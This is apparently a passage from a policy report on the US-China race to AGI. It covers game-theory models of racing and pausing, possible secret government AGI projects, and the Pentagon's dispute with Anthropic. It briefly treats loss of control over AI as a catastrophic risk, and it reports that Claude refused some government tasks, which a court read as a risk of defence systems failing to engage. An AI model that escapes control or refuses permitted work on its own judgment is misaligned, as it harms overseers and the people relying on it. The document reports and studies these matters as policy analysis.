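People who want the United States to race generally accept that AGI could be dangerous, but they argue that a state far ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner imagines a laboratory that, partway through very rapid progress, can't be sure its newest system will obey. The laboratory might need six months for more safety work, or have to move a large share of its computers from making AI smarter to making it controllable. It could do so and stay ahead of China if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months.

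He also proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise non-interference and share the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons. His precedent is nuclear technology, where the United States offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for limits on weapons. He thinks an earlier agreement would be too fragile, because either side could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking it.

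Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out two other reasons for speed before they argue against racing. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so every year of delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may also need very capable models to learn how to control them. If safety research can advance only as fast as AI does, slowing AI would slow safety research too, and the delay would improve safety less than it seems to.

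This is partly persuasive, because a developer with time to spare is better placed than one with a rival close behind. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States built a decisive advantage, or that it would accept American terms afterwards without a fight.

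Racing may also fail to produce a large lead. If the United States speeds up and China responds by doing the same, the gap could stay the same or shrink. That would bring about the close race that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous. His proposal for better laboratory security partly avoids this problem, because a government could use it to protect a lead without making anyone develop AI faster.

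Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond to the point about safety research by arguing that a faster race leaves less time to study each generation of models. If a new generation normally arrives every year and racing cuts this to six months, researchers have half as long to study each one. Some protections, such as new laws and political agreements between China and the United States, also have little to do with computer science and take time however clever the AI is.

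### Payoffs with and without a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how these disagreements affect the choice. Two states each decide whether to race, and each outcome has a value for each state. The first column of numbers reflects the view of those who favour racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of both states racing, because of the dangers, and the value of racing alone, because it may not bring a decisive advantage.

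| Outcome for one state | Case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival doesn't | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. A state gets 4 from racing and 3 from restraint if its rival holds back, and 2 from racing and 0 from restraint if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back.

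Adding the dangers makes a mutual race worse but doesn't change this logic. The doubts about a decisive advantage change it only slightly. In the last column, a state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Racing is therefore never the worse choice as long as the rival's decision is fixed.

The case against racing depends on China's decision not being fixed. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. On the numbers that favour racing, the United States would then get 2 by racing. If it held back, it would get 3 if China also held back and 0 if China raced. Restraint would therefore be better on average if the chance of China racing anyway was below one third. With the numbers in the last column, that threshold rises to two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers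 is meaningful, so these thresholds are illustrations, but they show how much it matters whether American restraint would influence China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think one state's decision whether to race would affect its rival's, because racing signals to the rival that it must race too. A state that holds back can also offer cooperation or threaten penalties, so restraint need not mean trusting the other side. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Those who favour racing can reply that this case worries them most, but they then need evidence that China would race whatever the United States did, and the public record doesn't provide it.

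Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave this out of their tables. If the chance of extinction were high enough, a mutual race would be worth less than 0, and a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that living under a rival's control would be almost as bad as extinction, would still rank the outcomes in the original order.

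### Whether the wait or the race is more dangerous

A state deciding how fast to develop AGI also has to consider the years before it arrives. In the Perry World House papers, Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in this period, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Governments will know that something powerful is coming, but not how close their rivals are or how those rivals would use it.

Kreps bases her reasoning on the security dilemma, in which one state's steps for its own safety make others feel less safe. The dilemma gets worse when nobody can tell whether a new capability is for attack or defence. Like Scharre, she thinks AI is harder to measure than ordinary weapons, so rivals may assume the worst. She compares this with the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

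She therefore thinks moving to AGI faster could be safer, because it would shorten the period of guessing. She also expects AGI to help afterwards, since a government might use it to predict how a rival would interpret a naval blockade or what economic damage its own sanctions would cause. If rival governments had similar forecasts, they might be less likely to start a war neither wanted.

Brundage thinks the speed of the competition is itself the danger, because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners. He says some companies used to hold back a new model for many months, but now typically allow days or weeks for outside testing. More efficient testing could explain part of the change, but he argues that if it explained all of it, companies would be fixing more of the known faults before release, and they don't seem to be. He expects the same pressure to be much more harmful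 once armed forces rely on the systems.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. If AGI is 15 to 30 years away, as Kreps assumes, a slower approach could add many years of suspicion. If Brundage is right that most of it arrives by the end of 2027, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so speeding up would save little time and take away some of the few months left for safety work.

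The more important difference is openness. Kreps defends fast development that rivals can observe through published test results and estimates of how much computing power each side uses. She acknowledges that an open state could be at a disadvantage against a secretive rival, and that China might prefer secrecy. Competition gives the United States a reason for secrecy too, and Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories locked down as tightly as possible. A race conducted in secrecy would bring AGI sooner, but governments would have to guess even more about each other's progress in the meantime.

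## Could the first AGI come from a government or classified project?

A state that wanted to reach AGI in secret would first need somebody to build it. Private companies build most frontier models today, so if nothing changes, the first AGI will probably come from a company that sells access to it. A government or classified project could get there first in one of these ways:

- A state builds AGI in its own laboratory.
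- A state takes control of private laboratories and finishes the work.
- A company builds AGI under a military contract.
- A company builds AGI for itself and keeps it secret, perhaps even from its own government.

The boundaries are loose. A contract with enough conditions can give a government as much control as a takeover would.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The best-known prediction of a government AGI project is in "The Project", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that the US government will start one by 2027 or 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the country would rush to build a computing cluster costing about a trillion dollars.

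He thinks a start-up can't keep its secrets from Chinese spies, and that a company's chief executive shouldn't command something that could decide a war. He also expects the last stage to involve frightening decisions about safety, which he would rather leave to a government with a chain of command than to competing companies.

He imagines the companies joining more or less voluntarily rather than being seized outright, in a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin. This makes the prediction harder to check, because the Pentagon already buys from AI companies. A fair test is who controls the researchers and computers that produce the newest models. By that test the Project hasn't started, at least in public, though most of the period he named is still ahead.

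### Whether AGI would be a weapon or an input

Some critics accept most of Aschenbrenner's forecast but doubt that governments would confine AGI to classified projects. Armies need electricity, steel and computers, yet no state has needed a Manhattan Project to get them. Governments buy them from private suppliers and protect only the last few steps of making a weapon. A factory that builds stealth bombers, for example, uses the same electricity as its neighbours and keeps the bomber's design secret.

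If AGI is an input of this kind, the Pentagon can buy an ordinary commercial model and keep secret only the data and tools it adds. Maven already works roughly this way. On this view nuclear weapons are a misleading comparison, because a bomb needs no adaptation for military use and has hardly any other use.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that a spy can copy a trained model but not a power station, so a government has more reason to guard the early steps of production. Unlike electricity, AGI also has a bottleneck, because only a few suppliers can make the best chips. A state can watch or restrict those suppliers, much as it can guard a uranium enrichment plant.

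The disagreement depends on how much work it takes to adapt a general model for military use. If officers have to spend months connecting a model to their systems, the comparison with electricity is good. If the model can break into a foreign power grid when anyone asks it to, it is already close to being a weapon.

Anthropic's Mythos models are an early case of the latter kind. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. On June 12, after the release of two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department reportedly ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic switched both off for every customer until the department lifted the order on June 30.

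For eighteen days, two frontier models existed that no customer could use, and the government did not have to buy or seize anything. This is some evidence against both sides, because the government treated a general model as too dangerous to sell freely but needed only an export rule to restrict it.

### What Washington has set up so far

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Despite the name, this was closer to a very large set of contracts than to a government laboratory. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing to AGI.

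Congress does not appear to have created the programme. The closest thing to it in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared with the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models for science and use AI agents to run parts of experiments. The department could use this platform for AGI research, but the mission's stated aim is to speed up science in fields such as energy and materials, and it relies on AI companies as partners.

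The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must forecast the development of advanced AI, explicitly including AGI, study what adversaries are doing, and propose policies for adopting and controlling the technology. Its report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. Working out what AGI would mean for the armed forces is a sensible precaution, but the committee has no laboratory, and it would be odd for Congress to create it if Congress already knew that a large AGI project was running.

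Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026. Its name only reflects the administration's new vocabulary, although it sounds like a government project to build AGI.

Government spending would be a better sign of such a project. The $46 billion that the administration has requested for government-owned AI infrastructure could buy computers to train a new model as well as to run commercial ones, though Congress seems unlikely to approve most of it. A state laboratory would also have to hire people who can earn far more at a company, and the Pentagon's AI office has had trouble filling much more ordinary jobs.

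### When a crash programme could work

A government can spend any amount on AGI and still fail if scientists don't yet know what to build. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) calls the period in which money would help the "runway". By then, researchers have made the main theoretical discoveries and can divide the rest of the work into engineering problems.

Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as an example. If the United States had spent 40 percent of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which problems to give to which teams. By 1942 physicists had divided the job into parts, such as separating isotopes and designing the explosives that set off the bomb, and many teams could work on them at once. Levin and Maas describe such a problem as having a large "surface area".

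Levin and Maas thought a crash programme for AGI would be effectively beyond the means of private companies. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak, a share worth about $80 billion a year in 2020. By comparison, the F-35 fighter costs about $16 billion a year over its lifetime, and building the Large Hadron Collider, a European particle accelerator, cost under $500 million a year.

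"Roadmap to a Roadmap" (Levin and Maas, 2020) uses "runway" for a period when the path to AGI is clear enough that a effort like the Manhattan Project could greatly shorten the time needed to reach it. The paper considers it most likely that a runway will appear but has not yet done so. It also allows that existing methods might already be enough with much larger models, or that no runway will ever appear because one cheap discovery will suddenly complete the work.

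The behaviour of well-informed people gives some evidence of how advanced the field was in 2020. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI. None had even a few billion dollars a year in funding, though several technology companies could have afforded to provide it. There were no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese project.

The evidence about funding has since reversed. The data-centre plan that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025 averages $125 billion a year. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That sum would have paid for a year of Levin and Maas's crash programme.

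By their reasoning, this is a sign that the field may have reached the runway. It's a fairly weak sign, because investors can make money from AI that falls well short of AGI, and they may also be wrong. Governments can misjudge this too. Levin and Maas count DARPA's Strategic Computing programme as an attempt to sprint for AGI before anyone knew how to build it.

The growth in private spending also weakens the case for a state laboratory. Levin and Maas defined a crash programme as one with very roughly ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. Ten times $125 billion is $1.25 trillion a year, or about 4 percent of American GDP, which is ten times the share that went to the Manhattan Project. The government could therefore no longer win easily by outspending everyone else. It could still speed up AGI by clearing land for power stations, giving one project priority access to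 new chips or combining the computers of rival companies, though combining them would be close to a takeover.

### What a takeover would require

American presidents can't simply seize a company they need. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Congress can grant such authority. In 1946 it put nuclear materials and technology under government control, but it did so through a public law, after the use of the atomic bomb had made the stakes clear.

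The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives a president the weaker power to require companies to fill government orders first. That makes sense for steel plate or vaccines, but it is much less clear that a president could use the law to make a laboratory retrain a model to do something the laboratory objects to.

A government that takes over an AI lab also has to keep the researchers. It could put guards in a data centre overnight, but if the people who know how to train the next model resign, the model it owns may soon fall behind. It could avoid this by offering good pay and an appealing mission, as the Manhattan Project did. That works better in an emergency, when the staff agree about the danger.

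The Chinese government would probably face less resistance to taking over an AI company. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and in 2025 the press reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither shows that Beijing plans a takeover.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test so far of the US government's power over an unwilling AI lab. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, and the military had used it widely. According to court filings cited in NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban*, this included the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

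Under Hegseth's January strategy, the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic asked for two exceptions. It didn't want Claude to power fully autonomous weapons, because it thought current models were too unreliable and would endanger troops and civilians. It also refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of their rights.

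The Pentagon answered that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. An official also told Gold (2026) that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" (*Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*).

The Pentagon has a point about who should decide. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work. The Pentagon's claim that existing law already rules out both uses Anthropic refused is less convincing. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after a review, so a contract for any lawful use could cover them. If the law did rule out both uses, the Pentagon would have given up very little by accepting the exceptions.

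Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that the Pentagon had threatened both to label the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its limits. He pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. The Pentagon went on to label the company a security risk rather than use the Act.

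### The supply-chain-risk label

On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label officials usually reserve for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban could have cut the company off from the cloud providers whose computers it needs.

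The formal letter to Anthropic was much narrower. According to Amodei, it barred contractors only from using Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. Gold reports that Microsoft's lawyers read it the same way and that the company kept offering Claude to other customers.

A Pentagon memo of March 6 then gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyberwarfare. Contractors had to stop using them on Pentagon work within the same period and certify that they had complied. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon if US faces ‘extraordinary’* reports that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors. The memo allowed exemptions for critical missions with no alternative. One contracts lawyer expected a rush of exemption requests, since many companies can't easily prove that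 no part of their software came from Anthropic.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company filed two lawsuits on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of the labels later that month, along with Trump's order to federal agencies. On August 27 she permanently struck down that label and Hegseth's broader ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it unlawful retaliation. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

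On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that the law in her case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. They held that the 2018 law has no such requirement, so even a well-intentioned supplier can be a risk because of what its product might do.

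The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains limits into Claude. Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed an operation abroad. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

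The evidence for that fear was weaker than it sounds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals and the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with its government models after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

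Her warning applies to other laboratories too, because every developer uses training to shape how its model behaves, and most can update the model afterward. If that alone makes a supplier risky, the Pentagon could make the same complaint about OpenAI or Google whenever it disagreed with them. The only complete remedy would be for the government to train its own model. So far, though, the Pentagon has preferred to find suppliers that accept its terms.

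### How much power the label gave the Pentagon

The Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude. Multiple people told the BBC that the military was still using the model against Iran, partly through Maven, about a month after Hegseth's deadline passed in late August. Staff had also used the Mythos models throughout the dispute. After the appeals ruling, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The National Security Agency, the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, reportedly also used Mythos, probably because of what it can do to foreign networks.

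The financial pressure on Anthropic was also limited. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, according to Harris and Cho. Anthropic says the label cost it billions in lost business, though no court has confirmed that figure. Investors were still willing to put record sums into the company two months after it lost in Washington.

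The government could exclude a laboratory from military work, but it did not get the unrestricted model it wanted. The threat of exclusion would probably work better on a company that depends on defence contracts, and it may also have made other laboratories more careful. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

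Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. As of late November, no decision appears to be public, and the ban on Claude in Pentagon work remains in force.

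Neither side seems close to a settlement. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. He said Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, and they are hard to reconcile with Claude's long use in Maven. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities" or its supply chain, a narrower claim than the department's earlier statement that it had stopped.

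### Companies under military contract

Anthropic's rivals quickly replaced it. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban, xAI had already signed that month, and Google and Microsoft followed within a few months, according to NDTV. The agreements the Pentagon announced on May 1 for its classified networks include Google and xAI, now part of SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

Under these contracts, the Pentagon runs copies of frontier models on its own networks, out of public view. Companies develop those models first, mostly for other customers, so the contracts aren't secret AGI projects. A contract could produce the first AGI only if the government paid for a model well ahead of anything on sale, or persuaded a company to give it the best version and sell everyone else a weaker one.

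There is a precedent for such an arrangement in the U-2 spy plane, which Lockheed secretly built for the CIA in the 1950s and first flew less than a year after the contract. Lockheed had no other customer for a spy plane, though, so secrecy cost it no sales. A laboratory that hid its best model would lose revenue from businesses worldwide, and the Pentagon would have to make up the difference. Its $200 million contracts of 2025 are far too small to do that.

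Restricted releases such as Mythos are a more realistic start. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic provided Mythos 5 "in collaboration with" the US government to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while the public got Fable 5, a related model made safe for general use. If the gap between restricted and public models keeps growing, the first AGI could reach officials and selected companies some time before the public hears much about it, but a private company would still have built it.

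### A company that keeps AGI to itself

A company might hide AGI because it gains more from using the model internally than from selling access. If the model can do the work of AI researchers, the company could use it to build a better one without helping competitors catch up. The company might also worry about theft, regulation or a government takeover.

A short period of secrecy is almost certain, because developers test new models before releasing them. A company could therefore have AGI for weeks or months before announcing it, even if it wasn't trying to hide it. The company might not be sure it had AGI, since people disagree about what counts.

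Keeping the secret for years would be much harder. Training and running frontier models is so expensive that most laboratories need customers or new investors, and the easiest way to impress them is to show them the model. Hundreds of employees would know, and some would leave for rivals or feel obliged to warn the public. A publicly traded company must also publish accounts, so investors would notice if it spent tens of billions of dollars on computers without releasing a new product.

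The company's government might learn of a hidden model before the public does. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a framework for working with developers to evaluate frontier models. But the framework is voluntary, so a company determined to hide a model could decline to take part.

### Hiding chips, power, staff and spending

The size of a secret project depends mostly on how much computing power it needs. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Suppose each processor does 10^15 useful operations a second, uses 2 kilowatts including cooling, and costs $50,000 including its share of the servers and cables. To finish one training run in a year, a project would need roughly the following:

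| Size of the training run | Processors | Power | Cost of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Grok 4 | 16,000 | 32 megawatts | $0.8 billion |
| 10 times Grok 4 | 160,000 | 320 megawatts | $8 billion |
| 100 times Grok 4 | 1.6 million | 3,200 megawatts | $80 billion |

These figures are rough, and a real project would need more computers for experiments and failed runs. Nobody knows which row, if any, would be enough for AGI.

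The project in the top row could be fairly easy to hide, because many ordinary data centres also use 32 megawatts and a satellite photograph might not reveal what happens inside. The project in the bottom row would use as much electricity as about three large nuclear reactors. Outsiders would see the power lines and cooling equipment, but a government could still run the project secretly inside a data centre that everyone believed was commercial. Levin and Maas point out that an AGI project could consist of secret support for private companies and needn't gather everyone at one remote site.

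Chips are harder to obtain quietly because few suppliers make the best ones. An American project could order them through a cloud company. A Chinese project would have to use Chinese chips or get around export controls, as many buyers have done. In a 2025 Center for a New American Security report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Many were older and slower than the processors in the table, and the chips went to many different buyers. A programme that had collected them all would probably have fallen between the top two rows of the table.

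A secret project's staff might reveal it even if its buildings went unnoticed. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, most of them in construction and factories. An AGI project could buy its machines ready-made and might need only the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner imagines, but many of the best ones are well known in their small field. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Today a rival could look for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, change jobs without explanation or disappear from conferences. This method is less reliable now because companies already keep much of their best work unpublished.

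Secret spending also has limits. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on all its intelligence programmes. Officials could hide $800 million in a budget that size, and perhaps $8 billion over several years. An $80 billion purchase would be very hard to hide from the members of Congress who approve the budget.

A covert project is therefore feasible, but at a size that would probably leave it behind the leading companies. It could compensate by starting with a finished model, either stolen or supplied under a classified contract, and using its own computing power only for further training.

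The other way for a small project to win is to know something that nobody else does. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic. Academics discovered it independently a few years later, and the British government didn't reveal its work until 1997. If AGI needs only one cheap discovery of that kind, as Levin and Maas thought possible, the team that made it might leave no sign in chip orders or electricity use.

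## What racing does to safety and to the risk of war

A team working on an AGI project, secret or open, has a reason to spend less time on making its system safe if it thinks a rival is close. Mathematical models can show how strong that reason is under given assumptions. Racing could also cause a war before anyone has AGI, if a state attacks a rival's project to stop it from finishing.

### How teams trade safety for speed

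In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

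Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number m reflects how much skill matters. When m is large, the teams' abilities differ so much that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

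Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/m.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is less likely to work. This costs it ε/n.

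The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost. Setting se/m equal to 1/n gives s = m/(ne), with a maximum of 1.

For example, two full enemies with m = 1 might both start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 and loses 0.005 in expected payoff, so both cut. At 0.5 the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both kept complete safety.

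The table gives the results for three races with m = 1, along with the risk of disaster when teams know more about capabilities.

| Race | Safety level if nobody knows any capability | Risk of disaster if nobody knows | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
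| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured m or e for a real race, but they do show how much the risk depends on enmity. If two teams know nothing about capabilities, halving the enmity between them removes the risk completely. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and m = 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that can win safely.

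Knowing more makes a disaster more likely, because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. When every team knows everything, the strongest always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of d, it chooses a safety level of d/e, up to 1.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower would have to drop below 0.3 to overtake it, which would give the follower less than a 30 percent chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the follower, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the lead were only 0.05, the leader would choose 0.1.

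This is an argument against Kreps's recommendation to publish test results and estimates of computing power to calm rivals. But it applies only to information about capabilities. The teams in the model can't prove to each other that they are taking precautions, and such proof could make both safer.

The model also assumes that precautions slow development. Abiri (2025) disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, citing companies that report faster development under well-designed governance. He is probably right about some precautions, since a test that finds a fault early can save months of work. But once a team has taken all the precautions that save time overall, any further ones will slow it down.

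Abiri also argues that moving faster doesn't give a country a lasting lead. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. That is a good reason not to give up safety for a lead, but states may not keep their safeguards, because in the model a leader takes the most risk when it has a close rival.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

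AGI may create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races regardless of what the other does. This depends on how the benefit of racing compares with the danger it adds. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) express that comparison as a single condition in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

In the model, two countries each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries also lose c, which represents dangers such as loss of control or war.

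Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that increase is worth more than c, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth less than c, mutual restraint is stable, because neither country gains by breaking it.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain from accelerating alone is 2. A loss of 1 is too small to prevent a race, but a loss of 3 can make restraint stable.

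| Outcome for one country | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

In the last column, each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back or racing. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The danger makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each country must believe the other will hold back.

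In the model, a country never holds back while its rival accelerates, because the harm, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining in adds no danger. That assumption is questionable, since two hurried projects could be more dangerous than one.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that develop AI over many rounds and earn something from it in each round. The probability that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round is p. Let R be how much more a country earns per round from mutual restraint than from accelerating alone. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable when R is greater than ((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].

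In the example with c = 1, the term in square brackets is 1. For restraint to hold, R must be above about 0.11 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and above 1 if the chance is 50 percent, so restraint gets harder as AGI approaches. If accelerating also brought in more money, R would be negative and restraint would fail in both cases.

Countries that can react to each other have another reason for restraint. If one accelerates, the other can accelerate permanently in response. This threat can deter racing when AGI is probably many rounds away and both countries do better if both hold back than if both race. It is much weaker when AGI is close, because a country that reaches AGI in the next round won't face many rounds of retaliation.

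### When self-interest favours a pause

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 to a state, and an uncontrolled superintelligence has a payoff of −C, where C can be larger than 1. If the winner takes everything, a rival's safe win is worth 0 to the state.

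A state that races has a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. A pause removes that risk but makes the state slower. For two equally capable states with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, the model gives these chances:

| Choice | Chance of a safe win for this state | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races alone | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Only its rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
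| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

If its rival pauses, a state's payoff is 0.5 if it also pauses and 0.695 − 0.123C if it races, so pausing is better when C is above about 1.6. If its rival races, pausing is better only when C is above about 9, because the pausing state gives up most of its chance of winning and still faces most of the danger.

When C is below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 9, each state pauses regardless of what its rival does.

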